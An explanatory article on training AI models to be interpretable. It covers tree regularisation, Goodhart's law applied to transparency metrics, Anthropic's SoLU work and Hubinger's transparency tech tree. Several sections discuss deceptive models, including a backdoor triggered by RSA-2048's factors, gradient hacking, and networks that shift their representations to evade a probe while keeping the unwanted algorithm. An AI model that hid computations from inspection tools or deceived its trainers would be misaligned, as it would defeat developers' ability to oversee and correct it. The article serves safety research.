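# Training transparency: training AI models to expose their internal algorithm so that it can be checked

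## What is training transparency?

Training transparency is the proposal to reward a machine-learning model during training for being understandable, so that people or software tools can later check how it reaches its answers. Some researchers call it training-enforced transparency. The idea comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a model can give good answers in every test but reach them in a way its developers would reject if they could see it. Training transparency adds a reward for readable internals to ordinary training, which rewards only the answers. This requires a transparency metric, a number for how readable the internals are. Most of the dispute over the proposal is about this metric because, by Goodhart's law, a proxy for a goal tends to become a worse measure of that goal once it is optimised.

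### What there is to understand

A neural network represents an input, such as text or an image, as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using stored numbers called weights, then applies a simple non-linear function. The intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every input. The weights are learned rather than chosen by hand. Developers start with random values, measure how wrong the outputs are with a single number called the loss, and run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

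Researchers who try to decipher a neural network's algorithm tend to assume that activations encode the variables of the computation, and that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, small parts of the network that each carry out one task. They also tend to assume that the circuits together implement an algorithm that a person could in principle follow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out these working assumptions. To test a guess about a circuit, researchers use ablation: they switch off part of the network, for instance by fixing its activations at zero or at their average value, and check which tasks the network can no longer do. A circuit is sufficient for a task if it still does the task with everything else switched off, and necessary if the network fails at the task without it. Using a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property,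 such as dishonesty, from the activations, takes less work.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs, not only the model's answers. This standard is demanding because many different computations can give the same answers.

### One behaviour, many algorithms

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, with output $y = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing the weights with $W_2 A^{-1}$ and $A W_1$ leaves every output unchanged, because the two new factors cancel, but it changes the hidden activations from $W_1 x$ to $A W_1 x$. A loss that depends only on outputs is therefore the same for every choice of $A$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks and finds that solutions with identical behaviour differ in how well a linear probe can read them and in how sensitive they are to noise.

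Recognisable algorithms can differ too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is the arithmetic of a clock with 59 hours. The networks usually learned to place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. From there one network followed the Clock algorithm: it added the two angles and scored each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. Adding angles this way takes multiplication, and the network got its multiplication from attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input act on another. When the researchers held attention constant, the network learned something else, the Pizza algorithm. It averaged the two points. The midpoint falls inside the circle, on a line whose direction depends only on $a+b$, and the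 network worked out which slice of the pizza it had landed in. The score for an answer is then

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It falls to zero when two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on an ordinary clock, so the Pizza network is weak on such pairs. It compensates by using several circles with different $w$. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three.

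*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, and so share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Anyone who wants to measure transparency therefore has to decide at which level the explanation should hold.

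Two networks can produce the same output through computations that differ mostly in how tidy they are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended experiment in which people bred images by picking the ones they liked. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that picture. Each hidden neuron in such a network can be displayed as an image, so the researchers could see all of both computations. The bred network had nearly one part for each concept, while the trained one split single concepts into redundant pieces and mixed together things that should vary separately. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same flaws, but they did not test any, and a network that draws one image is very different from a language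 model.

Behavioural tests may not reveal such differences. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small systems, one recurrent and one feedforward, whose outputs have the same probability distribution for every input, so no number of tests on that output can tell them apart. Recording from one internal unit gives 20-to-1 odds in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials.

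### Three routes to an understandable model

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, listed the options in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Inspection transparency means taking the trained model as it is and studying it with tools. Training transparency means giving the model an incentive to be readable while it trains. Architectural transparency means building the model from parts that are easier to understand to begin with, a decision tree being the usual example. Mark Xu, in *Transparency Trichotomy*, later compared them by three yardsticks:

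- scalability, or how easily a method extends to more parameters, data and computing power;
- gameability, or how far optimising against a tool makes the tool less useful;
- quality, or what level and type of understanding the method gives.

Inspection scales badly when people do it. Xu gives the example of a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which researchers examined the 64 features of the first layer and judged 28 of them to be Gabor filters, a standard kind of edge detector. This was only one layer, and the network is tiny by current standards. Xu thought much of this work might one day be automated, with people handling the edge cases, but also that tools that scale easily are more likely to be rough proxies and so easier to game. The quality of inspection depends on how thorough it is and how hard the model is to understand.

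When Xu wrote, no architecture designed for transparency could compete with ordinary black-box networks. Such architectures also offer less assurance than they seem to. MuZero, a game-playing program, has a component called the "value net", but its training doesn't guarantee that this component computes the value of a position and nothing else. Size is also a problem, since a decision tree is easy to read with five variables but not with five million.

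With training transparency, people do their work once, when they design the metric. After that, the method should scale with the model unless the metric takes too much compute. Its weakness is quality, because gradient descent can follow the metric only if the metric is a differentiable function of the weights, meaning that a small change in the weights gives a calculable small change in the score. A metric that people can write in that form will probably be simple, and Xu expected it to establish little more than whether some simple property is present. The method can be gamed to the same extent as the metric.

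A commenter on Xu's post objected that all three routes face the same problem: nobody knows what "understanding a model" means precisely enough to optimise for it. Xu mostly agreed, but replied that the choice of route still determines which kind of understanding to look for. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is most serious for training transparency, because training optimises whatever definition is written into the loss function, while a person inspecting a model can revise a vague definition as they work.

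Researchers also combine these routes. Xu suggested training networks to fall into separate clusters, so that inspectors can divide up the work of reading them, or penalising each component in proportion to how little anyone understands it. More recently, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the training data, the architecture and the training objective together.

### The training objective

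In its simplest form the proposal is one extra term in the loss. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ for the ordinary loss and $T(\theta)$ for the transparency metric, with higher values for more readable models. Training then minimises

$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, T(\theta).$$

The developer sets $\lambda$, which determines how much performance to trade for readability. A change to the weights lowers $J$ if it raises the task loss by less than $\lambda$ for each unit it adds to $T$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the model that minimizes $J$ may be perfectly readable because it does almost nothing.

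Readability need not always cost performance. Where many networks do the task equally well, as in the linear example, even a small $\lambda$ can favour the readable ones at no loss. The cost begins when the most readable network is not among the best at the task, and in language models it does seem to begin. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), setting more of a model's weights to zero, at a fixed total number of parameters, made its circuits simpler and its predictions worse. (That method imposes the zeros directly, so the share of non-zero weights does the job of $\lambda$.)

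*Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) gives a small medical example of the extra term. It trains a neural network on data from 812 patients with a blood cancer to predict five-year survival, and one of its two penalties pulls the network towards a second model that is simple enough to interpret directly. Choosing $T$ is difficult because a network can agree with a simple model on its predictions and still compute them differently, in which case the simple model is not a faithful explanation.

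### Readable internals or a particular reading

$T$ can stand for two different aims, which Hubinger separated in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Suppose a developer's interpretability tools indicate that a model cares about gold coins, which the developer does not want. The developer adds a term to the loss that rewards the reading "does not care about gold coins". If the tools are robust-to-training, meaning that they still give correct answers after training on their output, the new model does not care about gold coins. If they are not, the new model still cares about gold coins, even though the tools now indicate that it doesn't.

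Hubinger uses "training-enforced transparency" for a weaker requirement. The model is trained so that transparency tools work on it, but not to influence what they find. If ordinary training would produce a model whose goal is gold coins, this training should produce a readable model with the same goal. The developer can then discard it or change the training data.

An experiment may train a model to have readable internals, or it may train the model to produce a particular result from an inspection tool. Rewarding a network for having few connections is the first kind, because the reward does not depend on whether the network is honest. Penalising a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty is the second. Both can fail if the metric is flawed. A bad readability metric produces a model that scores well but remains hard to understand, and an inspector who tries to read it has some chance of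 noticing. When training for a particular result fails, the fault remains but the tool no longer detects it. Success in training for readability is therefore no evidence that a developer can safely train against a probe.

### Why train for it at all

Besides slow human reading, the other motive is that a loss on behaviour is not enough to rule out bad behaviour, even if the developer writes every kind of bad behaviour into it. Hubinger's 2019 post argues that such a loss guarantees good behaviour only on average, and only on inputs like those in training. A model that does some internal planning may also end up pursuing an objective other than the one the loss rewards. The hardest case is a deceptive model, which understands the training and behaves well in order to pass it. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, of a model that misbehaves only when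 its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers cannot build that input, so they cannot catch the model by its behaviour, but the check for the factors has to be somewhere in the weights.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reports an argument for training transparency from Olah, an interpretability researcher. Teachers ask students to show their work, and good tools would let developers give a model feedback on its process in the same way. Inspection at the end of training can only reject a finished model, but feedback during training might keep it from becoming unreadable.

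That hope assumes that training affects readability even where behaviour stays the same. The best recent evidence on this comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026; larger version October 2026). A model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a bad or odd habit to see whether their tools can find it. In this study, the researchers gave harmless habits to two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The habits were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring submarines into any military discussion.

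The team used seven training methods. Six of them trained the finished model further on sample conversations, documents describing the habit, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh mixed examples of the habit into the model's normal post-training, as less than 2.5% of the data. The team then adjusted the length and speed of training until each habit appeared about equally often whichever method was used. For example, the OLMo cake models gave the false baking advice on 23% to 31% of relevant prompts, compared with 3% for the unaltered model.

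The main reading tool was an activation oracle, which Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes as a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The oracle received the difference in activations between the altered model and the original on prompts unrelated to the habit, and another language model guessed the habit from the oracle's descriptions. Accuracy for the same habit varied widely between training methods. Habits from normal post-training were nearly always among the hardest to find. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the answers of models that already had a habit, again at matched rates. Accuracy averaged 41.1% for the directly trained models and 16.3% for their students, falling to 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. Shuffling the order of the training data for the cake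 models made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the spread.

The match in behaviour covers only one rate, and in the plain-language summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* the team suspected that the methods still left other differences in behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) suggests how much a single matched measure can miss. It gave pairs of networks with different training histories the same further training, and accuracy came to match in 16 of 20 pairs. Their internals still differed measurably, and the two members of a pair still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

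The ranking of methods also changed from one habit to the next, and sometimes from OLMo to Gemma, so the study doesn't identify a method that reliably makes models readable. None of its methods rewarded readability, so the differences were a side effect. The study leaves open whether a developer can produce them on purpose, using a metric that stays accurate when models are trained to score well on it.

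## Why can training on a transparency metric spoil it?

An early transparency metric came from work on medical prediction. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted doctors to be able to step through a network's prediction by hand in a reasonable time. People can't do that with thousands of weights, but they can with a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The team therefore trained networks whose answers a small tree could imitate, a method they called tree regularisation.

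### Tree regularisation

To score a network, run it on a set of training inputs and round each output to yes or no. Fit a decision tree to those answers (the network's answers, which may be wrong) and prune the branches that don't help on separate data. Then count how many questions the tree asks about each input and take the average, which is the average path length. Suppose that 80% of patients need one question, such as whether their blood oxygen is below some level, and 20% need three. The average path length is

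$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4.$$

Wu and colleagues preferred path length to the total number of questions in the tree, because a good tree may handle most cases with a few questions and use more complicated logic for a few outliers. Training adds a constant times the path length to the ordinary loss.

Gradient descent can't use the path length directly. A tiny change to a weight usually changes none of the yes-or-no answers, so the tree stays the same. Occasionally an answer flips and the path length jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to determine which way to move the weights.

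The researchers solved this by training a second, small neural network to estimate the path length from all of the first network's weights. Each training example paired a set of weights with the path length that the real procedure gives for them. Because the second network is differentiable, gradient descent can follow the slope of its estimate. Each step of ordinary training supplies only one example, so they added examples from randomly chosen weights and from other training runs. They also discarded old examples as the first network moved away from its starting point. The extra training time was modest. On speech recordings, one pass through the data took 2,116 seconds with a standard penalty on large weights and 3,977 seconds when it included refitting the second network. The researchers refitted only once every 25 passes, so the average was 2,191 seconds.

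The method worked as intended. On an artificial task, networks trained this way ranked positive cases above negative ones about 90% of the time with trees of path length 10, while networks with standard penalties needed path lengths of more than 25. Decision trees fitted straight to the data were noticeably less accurate, which is the reason to use a network at all. A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting death in hospital was odder because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

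### Flint's objection

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on why people can understand the things they design, criticizes this method on two grounds. First, the penalty makes the network's outputs resemble a tree's but does nothing to make its internal structure resemble one. Second, the tree disagrees with the network on 10–15% of test cases, and in those cases it can't explain what the network did.

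The complaint about structure is right, because the penalty depends only on the network's yes-or-no answers on the chosen inputs. If two networks give the same answers on those inputs, the procedure fits the same tree and returns the same length, so the penalty can't favour one over the other, however strong it is. Likewise, any metric that depends only on outputs would give equal scores to Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks, even though one is tidy and the other is tangled.

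One technical exception is that the second network takes weights as its input, so its estimates may differ for two networks that behave identically. Any such difference is an error, because the true path length is the same for both. Gradient descent will lower the estimate through such errors as readily as through real reductions in path length. Wu and colleagues did check that the estimate tracked the true length during training.

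We can sometimes distinguish algorithms by their outputs alone. For example, the Pizza algorithm for modular addition gives weak scores when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle, so testing those pairs can distinguish it from the Clock algorithm. This test requires graded scores and the right inputs, but tree regularisation rounds the scores to yes or no and uses whatever inputs are in the training data.

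Disagreement between the tree and the network is, if anything, a little higher than in Flint's figures. The 10–15% is Wu and colleagues' own summary, but their results by task range from 7% to 19%. Disagreement is highest for death in hospital from sepsis, the outcome on which the tree treated young patients strangely. Because the tree and the network gave opposite answers for nearly one patient in five, a doctor couldn't be sure whether the network treated young patients strangely too.

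The penalty also has no term for how well the tree fits the network. For example, a network might output yes on a scattered 10% of inputs, in a pattern too intricate for a small tree to capture. Pruning may then remove every branch and leave a tree that always outputs no without testing the input. This tree has a path length of zero, the best possible score, and agrees with the network 90% of the time. The penalty would reward this outcome, though there is no sign of it in the published results.

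*One way to think about ML transparency*, a blog post that explains the method to AI safety researchers, offers a more modest defence: the aim is to encourage networks to work in ways that are easy to inspect, and nobody has to trust the tree as a substitute for the network. A reader asked what happens if something goes wrong in a case where the tree and the network disagree, and got no good answer. The defence also depends on networks with tree-like outputs tending to have simpler internals. That may be true, but the experiments with tree regularisation didn't test it, because they measured outputs.

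Later work tried to make the trees fit the network better. According to *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, forcing a single tree on all inputs can produce a network that is neither readable nor accurate, so the paper uses a separate tree for each of several input regions chosen in advance. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) applies the same method to critical care and HIV data. Trees that fit better leave fewer cases unexplained, but they still imitate the network's decisions rather than its computation.

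A metric that can distinguish between algorithms must therefore use the model's weights or activations, as circuit size does. But such a metric can mismeasure the internals, and training on it pushes the model to exploit those errors.

### Goodhart's law as a matter of statistics

Let $V$ be a model's true transparency and $X$ the error of the metric, so that the metric is $M = V + X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer trains many models and keeps one that scores 4. Since $V$ and $X$ play identical roles in the sum, each must have the same expected value once the sum is known, and the two expected values must add up to 4. The model's expected true transparency is 2. Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, uses the same set-up for two thousand interventions, each tested in one noisy trial. In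 general, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$,

$$E[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, m.$$

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law. The metric exaggerates by a factor of two, but the chosen model is still almost certainly more transparent than the average one. About one model in 430 scores 4 or more. If a developer searches far harder and finds a model that scores 8, they can expect its true transparency to be 4, so the extra searching helped. A noisier metric exaggerates more. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, a model that scores 4 has an expected true transparency of only 0.4.

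All this assumes normal distributions, which make very large errors as rare as very high transparency. If the tool instead has a quirk that makes its error exactly 10 for one model in 1,000, raising the required score can make the selected models less transparent on average. Among models that score at least 4, about 30% score that high because of the quirk, and the average true transparency is about 1.5. Among models that score at least 8, nearly all do so because of the quirk, and the average is about 0.06, barely better than choosing models at random.

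If the error is heavy-tailed, this continues however high the bar rises. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a larger quirk can always be found. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but two of its theorems apply to any sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of whatever clears the bar approaches the overall average as the bar rises. If the probability of extreme errors falls faster than any exponential, as it does for a normal error, this expected value grows without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound.

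Selection can also do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it damages the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful for a metric that training has optimised, because the changes that produce errors also change the model. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails. When only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, they construct an example in which over-optimisation occurs.

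Measuring how heavy the tails are for an actual transparency metric would require a trusted measure of true transparency to compare it with, and a developer who had one would train on that instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same point about AI training in general. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, because the true goal has no formula. They conclude that training needs a fixed limit, and they think the harmful regime is plausibly the default. Their claim about the default is weaker, since the theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions. The little evidence available comes from reward models and is less worrying. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case.

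They also note that a reward with an upper bound prevents the catastrophic version. Many transparency metrics have a best possible score, such as a path length of zero, but reaching that score doesn't guarantee that a model is readable.

### Goodhart's law as the path of least resistance

Gradient descent changes one model step by step, whereas the statistical account treats training as a choice from a pool of finished models. Training can therefore lower the loss by exploiting an error in the metric, even if a random search would almost never find that error.

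Suppose a tool detects a computation the developer doesn't want and adds a penalty of 0.50 to the loss. Training can remove the penalty by changing the network's algorithm, which raises the task loss by 0.30. It can also keep the algorithm and shift the network's internal representation so that the tool no longer detects the computation, which raises the task loss by 0.02.

| Change to the network | Task loss added | Penalty removed | Change in total loss |
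|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Same algorithm, shifted representation | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| Same algorithm, shift made costlier | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

If the shift raises the task loss by only 0.02, it lowers the total loss by much more than changing the algorithm would, and the developer ends up with the old algorithm and a metric that shows no problem. If the shift raises the task loss by 0.40, changing the algorithm lowers the total loss by more, and training does what the developer intended. If each change would raise the task loss by more than 0.50, the network keeps its algorithm and still incurs the penalty.

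A stronger penalty doesn't help. Doubling it to 1.00 turns the first two results into −0.70 and −0.98, and the shift is still ahead by 0.28, because it adds that much less to the task loss than the real change does. The developer can try to make the disguise add more to the task loss, or the real change add less. It also helps if a disguise removes only part of the penalty. At the original penalty of 0.50, a shift that adds 0.02 to the task loss but removes only 0.20 of the penalty lowers the total loss by 0.18, which is less than the 0.20 from changing the algorithm.

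A simple change to a network can hide a computation from a transparency tool without affecting the task loss. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, the matrix $A$ changed the hidden activations without changing any output. If $A$ swaps two hidden numbers, a tool that reads the unwanted computation from one of them now reads the wrong number. Researchers who refitted the tool after the swap would find the computation again, so this disguise works only against a fixed tool. Only experiments can show how well refitting works for probes on large models.

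The table is a simplification because it compares finished networks, whereas gradient descent adjusts the current weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training may therefore never reach a disguise that adds 0.02 to the loss when complete, if the first steps towards it raise the loss by more than nearby alternatives. It may instead settle on a disguise that adds more to the loss when complete but lowers it at first, or on a mixture of disguise and real change.

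Other search processes have found routes like this. *Transparency Trichotomy* cites an electronic circuit that researchers produced by simulated evolution. People can normally understand a circuit from its wiring diagram. One of this circuit's logic gates had no connection to the rest, so an engineer working from the diagram would have removed it. But the circuit needed that gate, because evolution had used physical interactions that nobody foresaw.

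### Pressure from training and pressure from the model

This can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. A deceptive model would add its own pressure. In *Transparency Trichotomy*, Xu calls the pressure from gradient descent "outer-loop" optimisation and the pressure from a model that does its own planning "inner-loop" optimisation. Xu suggests that a deceptive model could use gradient hacking, which means behaving in training so as to steer the updates to its own weights, to stop a transparency metric from measuring what it is supposed to measure.

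Xu expected inner-loop pressure to be stronger than outer-loop pressure, and outer-loop pressure to be weak enough that training is less likely to spoil a metric in a harmful way. This ranking is tentative, because Xu also didn't know how hard it would be for a model to apply its planning to the metric at all. One argument for the ranking is that gradient descent finds only the disguises it can reach by small steps downhill, while a planner could in principle work out one that needs several changes at once. But gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step, and a model has no direct access to its weights. Even weak pressure is enough if the penalty for the disguise is only 0.02.

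The two pressures also call for different precautions. A developer can weaken the pressure from training by picking a metric that is easy to satisfy, such as Xu's proposal to check whether some broad property is present or absent. Once the model has the right result, the penalty is zero and gradient descent stops optimizing for the metric. A held-out check also helps, because gradient descent gets no information about a test that isn't in the loss. But a deceptive model might try to pass both kinds of test, because its goal is to pass inspection whether or not anyone trains on the results. Xu considered such a model the most likely thing to game the tools used on finished models. One precaution is to remove the information it would need to do this from the training data, which at the extreme means leaving out all information about people.

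### An early case: Softmax Linear Units

In one case at Anthropic, a network got around a readability measure without any planning. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to make single neurons in language models readable. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and paws. The researchers' preferred explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which causes some interference between features.

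They changed the function that the neurons apply. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with most going to the largest numbers. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each number by its share:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

A feature carried by one neuron, $(4,0,0,0)$, stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four, $(1,1,1,1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. This discourages the model from spreading features out. The method is a form of architectural transparency, with no reward for readability in the loss, but ordinary training still pushes against the restriction.

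SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but it made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size, hoping to improve training. The models recovered to perform like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size. But LayerNorm gives the same result whether or not SoLU has shrunk the whole list of activations, so a feature that SoLU suppressed for being spread out can return at full strength. The researchers came to believe that this accounts for at least part of the recovery. In terms of the table, giving up superposition reduced the model's effective size by a third or more, and LayerNorm offered a way to keep some superposition with almost no penalty.

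Members of the team measured readability by looking at text on which a neuron fired strongly, for one or two minutes per neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked it readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, an ordinary one and a SoLU one at each of five sizes. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were readable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU ones. In the largest size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU alone can't explain the whole gain.

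The evidence of hidden features comes from comparing activations before and after LayerNorm. The readability test used the activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network uses those after it. One researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly where they described body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern. After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The sorting was informal, not blind, and covered only one neuron, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features were passing through as small activations. The team warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood all the features.

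The researchers later became less confident in the measure as well. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would tend to have one meaning in general. In a note added after publication, they say that further experiments made them less optimistic about this, at least when one tries to optimise for strong activations with a single meaning. This is a modest case of Goodhart's law, because a correlation that was good enough for describing ordinary models became a poor guide for designing new ones. A comment on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online summary of the work, places the work in a longer history of interpretability methods that convinced their inventors but later turned out not to work as well as people had thought. The team still considered SoLU a net gain, because it let them read many neurons in the first layers of language models, where they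 had made almost no progress before.

### Nobody can say exactly what to optimise

Even if developers could block every disguise, they would still have to decide what the metric should measure. The commenter who told Xu that nobody can define "understanding a model" pointed to specific gaps. Inspectors can see that part of a network works as a filter, but they probably couldn't tell whether a set of filters is wired together into a search algorithm. Nobody knows whether the clusters Xu suggested training for matter for ruling out bad behaviour. For training, the commenter's example was tree regularisation, which they considered the wrong metric, with no known replacement.

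Xu conceded that *Transparency Trichotomy* makes roughly no progress on this "hard problem", but replied that the choice of route narrows down the kind of understanding to look for. Training transparency narrows it down a great deal, because the definition has to be reduced to a number that a computer can calculate millions of times with little compute, and that has a usable gradient.

Existing definitions of transparency are not nearly precise enough to train on. *One way to think about ML transparency* counts an algorithm as understandable if a person can study it for a few hours and then execute it with a pen and blank paper. Readers pointed out that a large decision tree fails this test. They also noted that any network could pass it, because someone with unlimited time who knew the training data and procedure could retrain the whole network on paper. The author replied that knowing how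 a model was trained is different from understanding the model, and that the definition was not meant to be precise.

Flint defines an object as understandable if there is a simple and accurate story about it and its parts are understandable in the same sense. The story must be simple for a person. People easily follow complicated social situations but struggle with abstract algebra, although the algebra has a shorter description. Flint suggests measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest description that uses concepts a particular person already has.

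These definitions all refer to a person, and a loss function has to replace the person with a formula. This replacement is one source of the error $X$. Xu mentions that one could train a model to predict human inspectors' judgements and use its predictions as the metric, much as developers train reward models on human preferences. This avoids writing the definition down, but the result is another learned score with its own errors, and the same question about tails applies to it.

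*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint about some researchers' proposal to measure progress in interpretability by results on safety tasks. It argues that the field will then keep whatever work scores well, whether or not that work produces understanding. On this view, researchers can improve a score without improving understanding, just as gradient descent can, though people can at least notice this and change the score.

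The objection is strongest against a metric for understanding in general. Developers may not always need one, since for some purposes it would be enough to know that one particular mechanism, such as a check for a secret trigger, is absent. The commenter would reply that nobody knows which mechanisms to rule out. Without a definition, developers can't prove that a metric is right before using it, but they can train a model on it and compare the score with evidence that wasn't used in training.

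## How robust must the metric be?

A tool that reports whether a model has some property can be accurate on finished models and still fail when a developer trains on it. To inspect finished models, a developer needs the tool to be accurate on the models that ordinary training produces. To train on the tool, the developer needs it to be accurate on the models that emerge when training rewards its report, which is harder because training has selected those models for a good reading. This requirement is the robust-to-training condition from Hubinger's gold-coin example. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, from June 2022, places tools that meet it among eight levels of transparency technology.

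### Questions about a part and about the whole

Hubinger distinguishes best-case questions about a model from worst-case ones. "Is this neuron a cat detector?" is a best-case question, because the inspector chooses which part of the model to try to understand. "Is there a cat detector anywhere in this network?" is a worst-case question. One example is enough to answer yes, but to answer no, the inspector has to rule out every neuron and every group of neurons that might detect cats together.

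Safety mostly depends on the worst case. A developer wants to know that no part of a model is dangerous, and finding that one circuit is harmless is little evidence about the others. Even if researchers could explain 95% of a model's circuits, which would be remarkable, deception could still be in the other 5% or in how the well-understood parts interact. Testing can't rule this out if nobody can build the input that triggers the bad behaviour. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have found.

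Worst-case questions also require much lower error rates. A tool that wrongly flags one component in 10,000 is fine for studying a single component, but on a model with a million components it raises about 100 false alarms. Making the tool less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a component it should flag.

A commenter on the post preferred the names "partial" and "comprehensive", and expected progress on the partial kind to leave most of the hard parts of the comprehensive kind unsolved. The commenter thought researchers first need a way to find parts of a network that exchange information with the rest only through a narrow channel, so that they can rule out all other interactions. Another reader wondered whether a helper network could learn to imitate people using transparency tools and then work through the whole model, but doubted this would be enough, since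 a helper trained on the parts people can already read may fail on the harder ones. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the common argument that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, a view its author once held.

### Eight levels on two axes

One axis of the tech tree is how well the tools keep working when they are used in training. The other is how much of the model they cover and whether they still work on a deceptive model.

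| What the tools cover | Read a finished model | Explain how training shaped it | Stay accurate when trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | (part of level 7) | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Most research on circuits belongs to level 1. Hubinger's main example of level 2 is the "induction bump", a sudden change early in the training of language models, when they develop components that continue repeated sequences. With tools at level 4, developers could determine whether a non-deceptive model has learned a certain fact, and at level 5 they could also explain why it learned that fact. At level 7 they could detect deception as it emerges, though not necessarily remove it.

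Hubinger doesn't make interpreting a deceptive model after training a separate level, because he suspects that only someone who watched its planning develop during training could do it. A reader replied that Hubinger had shown this to be one way to interpret such a model, but not the only way.

Each level requires the ones it builds on, but they are not enough to reach it. Hubinger expects partial progress on several levels at once, with the training axis being the easier of the two. Hubinger thinks the most likely route to level 4 goes through level 3. If developers can safely train on readings of single parts, they can use training transparency to make every part of a model readable and then inspect the whole model.

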